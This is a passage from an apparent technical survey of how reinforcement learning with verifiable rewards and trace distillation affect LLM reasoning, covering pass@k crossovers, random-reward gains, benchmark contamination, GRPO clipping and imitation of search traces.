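|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

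The trained model does much better when each problem is attempted only once. With enough attempts per problem, the base model overtakes it, because the base model still occasionally solves the harder problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version on pass@128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained model could. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

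A model given hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck, so the team read the traces for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky answers are also unlikely in programming, because the code has to pass a set of tests. The team also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, but this analysis covered only two AIME problems.

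The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can produce the solution, but it can't identify which of the 256 answers is correct. Training that raises its success rate to 90% makes the model much more useful, even if the solution was not new.

### Replies from longer training and combined skills

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer could overtake the base model. The developers of ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, argued in 2025 that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested four models, including ProRL and DeepScaleR, on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. Each model could write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer.

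| Model | Lead over starting model at k = 1 | At k = 128 | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

ProRL gained the most on a single attempt but still fell behind with many attempts, so longer training did not remove the effect in that case. The two larger models showed no clear loss. All four started from models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so this comparison differs from one with ordinary base models.

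Yang also found that many of the published crossings are fragile. Across nine public models tested with shorter token limits, only one narrowly met the statistical criterion, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues had relied on most did not meet the criterion. However, some of these tests were unlikely to detect a small loss, so they don't rule one out. Changing the token limit alone could also change the result. DeepScaleR fell behind its starting model with a limit of 32,000 tokens but never with 8,000, because the shorter limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and only 12.2% of DeepScaleR's.

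Where the crossings were real, training made hard problems easier on average, but the success rate fell to zero on 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. For example, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, usually even after Yang gave them up to 4,096 tokens of a correct trace to continue from.

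Another reply is that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills by combining old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues which Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), argues for this view. Such combining is hard to distinguish from sharpening. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it almost never produced the complete solution. The AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues is an example of this kind of combination, though it needed partial credit.

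Other results from 2026 suggest that the outcome depends on where training starts and what the model sees along the way:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and found gains in both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model first went through supervised training on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. A limit of 32 attempts may be too low to reveal a later crossing.
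- Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write traces for a small number of problems at the edge of the trained model's ability, and then ran reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5 points.
- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity became no better at detecting planted reasoning errors, so there was no sign that the model had become better at recognising mistakes.

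Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR usually sharpens small and medium-sized open models, making behaviours they already have more likely. It does not support the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model.

### Learning when to use a behaviour

A base model may be able to backtrack or check a result but do so at the wrong moments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning mainly improves this timing. They tested this by trying to make base models behave like reasoning models without retraining them.

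The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's internal activity. For each type, they then found a steering vector, a fixed pattern they could add to the base model's activity to bring out that kind of reasoning. Finally, they ran the two models side by side. When both models predicted the same next token, the base model continued without steering. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to choose a type of reasoning and added the matching vector to the base model's activity.

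For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering about 5–12% of the base model's tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, on average. For four models that had learned by copying DeepSeek-R1's traces, steering closed only 11% of the gap. The control experiments covered two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, for which the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the type of reasoning at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

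The result was weaker than the average for larger models on harder problems. On MATH-500, the 32B base model scored 61.1%, the steered version 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so steering closed about 60% of the gap. Steering also relied heavily on the reasoning model, because the researchers fitted the vectors to predict its tokens and used it to determine when to apply them. The experiment shows that a few simple adjustments can bring out much of the improvement, but those adjustments may carry some of what the reasoning model learned.

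Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern by replacing tokens instead of steering. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write each answer, but used the token chosen by a GRPO-trained version of the model wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one.

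They also tested sharpening directly, by sampling so that the base model's likely answers became even more likely. This did not consistently improve results on AIME, so the trained model's advantage involved more than a stronger preference for what the base model already favoured.

Adding words of reflection did not work either. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the borrowed changes were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

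## Why random and wrong rewards sometimes improve reasoning

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviours more frequent, the reward may not have to be accurate to raise a model's score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on increasingly bad rewards. At the extreme, a coin toss decided whether each answer earned 1 or 0, so the reward carried no information about correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and its accuracy after 300 steps of GRPO had changed as follows:

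| What earned the reward | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The correct final answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They suggest two reasons why this might help. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward may reinforce reasoning that is largely sound. The model also gets the reward only if the checking program can read its answer, which encourages good formatting.

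Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved only with correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with correct or majority-vote rewards. Both stayed roughly flat or got worse under spurious rewards, which are unrelated or opposed to correctness.

Coin-toss rewards give right answers no advantage on average, even if most of Qwen's answers are right. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the effects cancel. The improvement must therefore come either from some part of the training that favours certain answers or from individual runs that happen to drift in a helpful direction.

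### A habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards eventually raised the share of its MATH-500 answers containing Python code from 65% to 95.6%. The model had no way to run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a short program, generated the program's output itself (10.816653826391969) and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without.

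Much of the gain came from the model switching from words to code. After 150 training steps with random rewards, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model made this switch. On problems it had answered in code all along, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. The model was using code more often, with no sign that it had become better at it. Accuracy also rose on problems that it ended up answering in words, so the switch to code can't explain the whole gain.

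The researchers then directly changed how much code the model wrote. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding answers that avoided repetition also helped, so the model had more than one useful behavior that training could bring out.

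Putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question raised accuracy to 68.8% without training, which casts doubt on the starting score. Training with random rewards had raised it to 70.8%. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help, but a model this sensitive to its prompt can improve a great deal without learning any mathematics.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a likely reason for the low starting score. The official chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, considerably lowers the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restores the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing them with official and standardised evaluations.

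### Clipping and likely tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains mainly to GRPO's clipping. As long as a token's probability stays within 20% of its value at sampling time, the pushes from rewarded and penalised samples cancel on average. Once it rises above that range, rewarded samples stop pushing it up while penalised samples still push it down, so the net push is downward. The reverse happens when it falls below the range.

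| Probability at sampling | Lower limit (× 0.8) | Upper limit (× 1.2) | Where the net push turns downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | nowhere, since no probability exceeds 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | above 0.024 |

On this account, training gradually strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, because it can raise the probability of likely tokens by more than that of unlikely ones. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which usually writes code and is right more often when it does. It wouldn't help OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code in 98% of its answers but gets only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the others.

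Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it. Across several random seeds, the unclipped runs showed no meaningful gain on average, though some still reached high accuracy. Two of the three methods for avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone could explain why little changed.

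Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation compares the sizes of the two effects, not their averages. Under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate, so the ratio doesn't rule out clipping as a cause. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely in some set-ups. In one of these runs, the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, rose from 65.6%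 to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150.

The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping more prominent than the first version did. Shao and colleagues also state in the revision that the large gains Qwen models can make from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. To test for it, they gave models the first part of each problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

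Given the first 60% of each problem, the models reproduced the remaining text exactly at these rates:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama, so it had clearly seen much of the benchmark. Qwen showed no such recall on the two newest sets in the table, which came out after the model.

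In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 percentage points, but on AIME 2025, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so ten points is about three problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining.

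For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. The answers were often long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best score the untrained model reached in 16 samples. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

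These results are evidence that contamination was a major cause of the MATH-500 gains, but long calculations also differ from competition problems in other ways. A habit such as setting up a problem in code may help much less when the problem is already a bare expression. So the lack of improvement on long calculations doesn't prove that all the gains on MATH-500 came from memory.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) proposes that contamination affects training because spurious rewards may activate a latent capacity for memorization, leading Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers where it would otherwise reason in a more general way. The rise in code is compatible with this hypothesis. Wu and colleagues saw valid Python in Qwen's answers to truncated problems, and suspect that its training data included the problems with worked solutions. More code could therefore reflect a useful method,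 a remembered solution or both. But stored answers don't seem to be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes helped on newly generated problems in a later experiment.

### Lower entropy and stronger models

Chen and colleagues also examined whether random rewards help by lowering entropy. When entropy falls, the model gives its most likely answer more often, which raises accuracy if that answer is right.

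Clipping lowered entropy in their runs, but accuracy also improved without clipping, even though entropy rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful gain. If a model often prefers a wrong answer, lowering entropy will only make it more confident in that answer. Lower entropy can therefore accompany a gain in accuracy but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

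Chen and colleagues put more weight on how strong the model is relative to the training problems. If n of the G answers in a group are right, true rewards give those answers a total credit of n(G − n) ÷ G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When a coin toss sets the rewards instead, this credit averages zero, and they call the loss damage. In a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 with eight right answers and 1.75 with 14, and in the second case it also varies less from group to group. They argue that strong models are therefore damaged less by random rewards and are more likely to improve.

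The formula explains smoother training better than it explains improvement. It gives the same damage, 1.75, when only two answers are right. When a coin toss decides the rewards, the total credit for right answers averages zero however many there are, so nothing in this calculation pushes a strong model towards right answers. Chen and colleagues add that, when most answers are right, a smaller part of the damage comes from groups in which mistaken rewards outnumber mistaken penalties. This point is also about damage, and doesn't explain why training would move the model towards right answers.

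Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the idea that a model's strength matters. The Llama model trained on R1's traces improved under random rewards, as did QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. They take this as evidence against contamination as the explanation, because the small Qwen model is probably contaminated too. But they also note that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't rule out that explanation.

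Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation and found that random rewards could make reasoning worse.

### Narrow sets of training prompts

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training on the maths problems raised the model's scores, but training on the conversation prompts hardly changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

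Clay and colleagues explain this by how often the model samples each answer. On a narrow set of problems, the model keeps writing the answers it already favours, so random rewards go to those answers most often. If they are right, accuracy rises. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce all kinds of text, and the model's output becomes more disordered. This account is incomplete, because methods such as GRPO, which subtract the group's average reward, also penalise frequent answers more often. Repeating a few prompts may still let chance updates accumulate, where a broad set would dilute them.

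Random rewards on the narrow set of 100 maths problems lowered OLMo 3's GSM8K score from 86%, after supervised training on examples, to about 32% by step 400. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. So a narrow set seems to confine the change to one subject, where performance can rise or fall. The result also counts against the idea that stronger models benefit, although the training problems may have been harder for OLMo 3 than GSM8K was.

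The two Qwen sets differed in both subject and size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practising only maths from the effect of repeating the same 100 problems.

### Two checkpoints trained on identical samples

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two unfinished checkpoints of the 7B OLMo-2 model on the same data. One came from the end of the main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other came just 5 billion tokens later, in mid-training, when the developers switch to a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused data.

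Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, which the researchers stored together with random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, in 16 runs of 500 updates per combination. The test consisted of newly generated school-style word problems:

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best run's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
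| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many right answers the samples contain. It can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards. Memorized answers are also an unlikely cause, since the test problems were new. Something about the checkpoint itself must matter, and it had changed within 5 billion tokens.

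The mean gains are much smaller than those of the best runs. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points. All 16 runs together gained about 72 points, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. The 80% result shows that random updates can occasionally improve this checkpoint a lot, but not that they usually do.

### Prompts without a problem

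Mao and colleagues next removed the maths problems from the training prompts. They used a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the word problems. In one condition, the prompt contained instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line, but random tokens replaced the question. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. Each condition had 32 runs, all with random rewards.

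The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation in every run. The 68.5% is again a best result, not a typical one, but both conditions had the same number of chances to produce an unusually high score. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The model was trained without any questions, so it can't have learned or recalled the answers to them. But the instruction prompted it to write something in the form of a maths solution, and random updates could make some ways of writing it more frequent. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be superficial, and that the model may simply have found a more reliable way of producing answers it could already work out.

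### Reachability and the stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest average score a model could achieve, starting from its current state, with any of the allowed training methods and a given budget. When those methods use no information about correctness, the average score from random-reward training is a lower limit on reachability.

They prove that random rewards meet this condition. If the answer key were swapped for a different one, training with the same random draws would produce exactly the same model, because training never uses the key. Choosing the best of 16 runs by test accuracy does use the key, so the proper measure of random-reward reachability is the mean gain rather than the best-run figures.

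The team then trained checkpoints from across OLMo-2's pretraining with true and with random rewards. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens, neither reward helped. The mean gains were 0.4 points with true rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- **Receptive.** After 3,896 billion tokens, true rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by 79.5 points on average. Random rewards raised it by 4.3.
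- **Autodidactic, or self-taught.** After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the gain.

The effect of random rewards varies widely within the last stage. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A checkpoint's place in training therefore doesn't reliably predict whether random rewards will help it.

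The order of the stages was similar for programming and for questions about invented facts, though the timing differed. Large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training for OLMo-3-7B than for OLMo-2, and did not appear at any of the SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoints tested. The results suggest that a model must acquire some usable skill before random updates can bring it out. Current accuracy is a poor guide to that skill. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but in their best runs with true rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

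### What a gain without information can show

A reward assigned at random carries no information about which answers are right. If accuracy still improves, the skill must have come from earlier training, with the prompt helping to bring it out. The clearest example is writing code, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did in most of its answers before any reinforcement learning began.

A model's score could rise because it uses a sound method, remembers a solution or follows the answer format more closely. Telling these causes apart requires testing on new problems, measuring the starting score with a fair prompt and averaging over many runs, and few of the experiments do all three. Shao and colleagues tracked the model's use of code rather than backtracking or self-verification. Their result makes it plausible that training can make a reflective phrase more common even if the reward doesn't depend on what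 the phrase does, but they did not test this directly.

Models can still learn from true rewards even when random rewards also raise scores. The two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, as it did with random ones, but then gradually wrote less as its reasoning in words became more accurate. At OLMo-2's receptive stage, training from the same starting model gained 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

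Very noisy rewards can also carry useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checking programs, gives a formula for how much. If a checker accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of the right ones, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to 1 − *a* − *b*. Flipping 40% of the rewards therefore leaves 20% of the signal, and rewarding answers by coin toss leaves none.

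In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When half were flipped, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level. Tolerance for bad rewards therefore also depends on the model.

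## Learning reasoning behaviours by copying traces

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally. Supervised imitation doesn't have this limit, because the model learns from text written by another model, a person or a search program. Researchers usually call this imitation supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or distillation when a stronger "teacher" model writes traces for a weaker "student".

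### Scoring each token against a given trace

In imitation, the model reads a problem and part of a trace, and training makes the trace's next token more likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum over all the tokens of

−log p(next token | problem, trace so far)

Suppose the model is training on the invented Countdown trace, where "29 + 3 = 32. Let me" is followed by "check". If the model gives "check" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The upward push on the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push is 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Imitation therefore pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

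GRPO also makes larger updates on unlikely tokens, but only after the model has sampled them. Imitation trains the model on every line of reasoning in the traces, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Copying can therefore teach the model a behaviour it would almost never have sampled. This may be why, in experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, steering did little to close the gap between a base model and one trained to copy DeepSeek-R1.

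The same loss can teach a model to write the words that go with a behaviour without doing what they describe. The model lowers its loss by predicting "let me check" where the trace has it, whether or not it checks anything. It may predict the phrase from surface cues, such as a finished calculation just before it. During training, the text before each token always comes from the teacher, so the model gets no practice at noticing its own mistakes. It also learns to copy the teacher's mistakes. Imitating the invented trace would make 25 + 4 = 29 a more likely first move, although it doesn't lead to a solution.

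Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained models to backtrack from wrong moves without training them to make those moves. They built Countdown examples from the start of a correct solution, a wrong move and a special token meaning "backtrack", and computed the loss on everything except the wrong move. They report a gain of over 40% compared with imitating only the best solutions, using Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters. Some of this gain may come from search rather than training, because a program also sampled several continuations from the model, went back one step where the token appeared, and kept the path to which the model gave the highest probability.

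### Distilled models and small datasets in early 2025

DeepSeek used R1's traces to train much smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these included Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which learned from about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek also trained a 32B model directly by reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the reinforcement-learning model. Mistral ran a similar comparison on a 24B model and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91.

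Later reinforcement learning on the same 32B base model did better, so DeepSeek's early result was evidently not a fixed limit on what direct reinforcement learning could do at this size. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores over three tests of 93.6% for the model from the *DAPO* project and 91.4% for the model distilled from R1. Another model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy. The tests may also have been too easy to separate the top two models properly, since both scored above 90%.

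Other groups tried to distil reasoning with far less data. In early 2025, s1 and LIMO each used only about a thousand carefully chosen examples. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 traces from R1 to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, raising its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well, so the model probably did not need to acquire much new knowledge.

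Seven of the eight student models that Li and colleagues trained improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B gained little on olympiad problems. Before training, it solved under 10% of them when given eight attempts at each. For the models on which they tested this, one answer after distillation was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers before it. So what a student can already do seems to matter even when it learns by imitation.

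Training on a small set of traces can also make a model worse. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a version of the s1 data, 1,000 difficult questions with traces from R1. Its average on competition maths fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. The official 7B model trained on this data scored 11.7%. RLVR on the same questions left the average almost unchanged, at 24.5%. The team argues that a weak student model overfits to a few long, complicated demonstrations, and that it learns nothing from outcome rewards on questions where all its samples fail.

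Their own method combines the two signals. It splits the teacher's solution into steps and gives the student the first few. The student generates its own reasoning and then writes the next step. The reward for that step is 2M ÷ T, where M is the number of characters that match the teacher's version and T is the total length of both versions. The student can learn from this even if it never completes a solution, and it doesn't have to copy the teacher's reasoning. The average rose to 27.6%, and to 28.3% when RLVR followed.

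### What the student needs from a trace

Li and colleagues also damaged the traces in various ways to find out which parts the student was learning from. They took 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. These are the average scores on four maths benchmarks:

| Traces used for training | Average score |
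|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

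Wrong answers and missing keywords did little harm, which is consistent with the earlier finding that failed solutions could prime Llama for reinforcement learning. The small differences among the highest scores may be noise, since removing 20% of the keyword sentences gave 62.3%, slightly worse than removing all of them.

The team concludes that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does, but the collapse to 2.7% counts against the second claim. With 70% of digits replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, because a random digit is right one time in ten, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. The correct digit is therefore still the best guess wherever the student can work it out. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers at random. A capable student can apparently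 ignore a lot of wrong digits as long as the correct one remains the most common.

Shuffling keeps each step intact but breaks its connection to the steps before it. This removed most of the gain, even though the resulting students wrote even longer answers, with more reflective words, than the student trained on correct traces. Over 92% of their answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted made the student use reflective words 45 times as often but left its score at 53.5%, slightly lower than before training.

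These students clearly show a verbal habit. They copied words that signal reconsidering from traces in which those words were no longer related to the preceding steps. The student trained without those words did well, so the words aren't necessary either. It needed examples in which one step responds to another.

A correct, coherent trace can still be poor training data for a particular student model. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built traces from the student's own attempts at questions that require combining facts from several documents. A stronger model corrected the attempts, and they kept the version that best helped an untrained copy of the student reach the right answer. Training Qwen3-8B on the answers alone raised its score on the training benchmark from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered its score on a related benchmark from 51.6% to 47.9%. With the rebuilt traces,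 the scores were 58.4% and 68.6%.

### Copying the record of a search program

Researchers can control exactly what a model copies by training it on the record of a search program. The 2024 *Stream of Search* project wrote out the runs of several search algorithms on Countdown as text, including dead ends, and trained a language model on them. According to Yang and colleagues, the project hoped the model would learn what the algorithms had in common and discover new strategies.

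Qin and colleagues tested whether copying searches is worthwhile. They trained two kinds of small network from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking models learned from full records of depth-first search, including dead ends, while the direct solvers learned only the correct path from each successful search.

At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct solver made many short attempts and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers compared the two at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations rather than tokens because the computation for a single trace grows with the square of its length.

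The direct solver did better than the backtracking model on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. One reason is the quality of the searches that the backtracking model copied. Depth-first search solved only 57% of the Countdown games, and the model trained on it made mistakes on much the same problems. Making this model larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't help, because it was already close to the limit set by its training data. The direct solver found most of its solutions within ten attempts, far fewer than the search program needed. For Sudoku, the program combined search with seven strategies that people use and solved 98% of the boards, so the model had much better examples to copy. Sudoku's search tree is also much deeper, with about 60 empty cells to fill compared with three moves in Countdown, and the team found that deeper problems benefit more from backtracking.

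Another reason is that the traces were too wordy. When the researchers left one intermediate step of the search out of the traces, so the model had to work it out without writing it down, the Countdown model did about as well as the direct solver. Mixing 32 search strategies also helped, but less.

The team then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, on the same games as before. The backtracking model solved nearly 70% at full length, more than the program it had copied. It also solved a different set of problems from the program when both were allowed the same number of mistakes, so it was no longer following the copied routine as closely. The direct solver improved to a little over 40% on the first attempt, but, as in the earlier examples of sharpening, its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped much less.

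These results suggest that a network can learn a crude search procedure by imitation and then improve it through training with outcome rewards. However, the networks were tiny and trained only on their game. The comparison also depends on being able to recognise a correct answer among many attempts quickly and reliably, which is possible in both games but not in many real tasks.

### Does copied reasoning carry over to new tasks?

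Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known negative answer in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks was a card game close to Countdown, in which the player makes 24 from four cards. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a version in text and a version with images. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored as follows under the changed rules:

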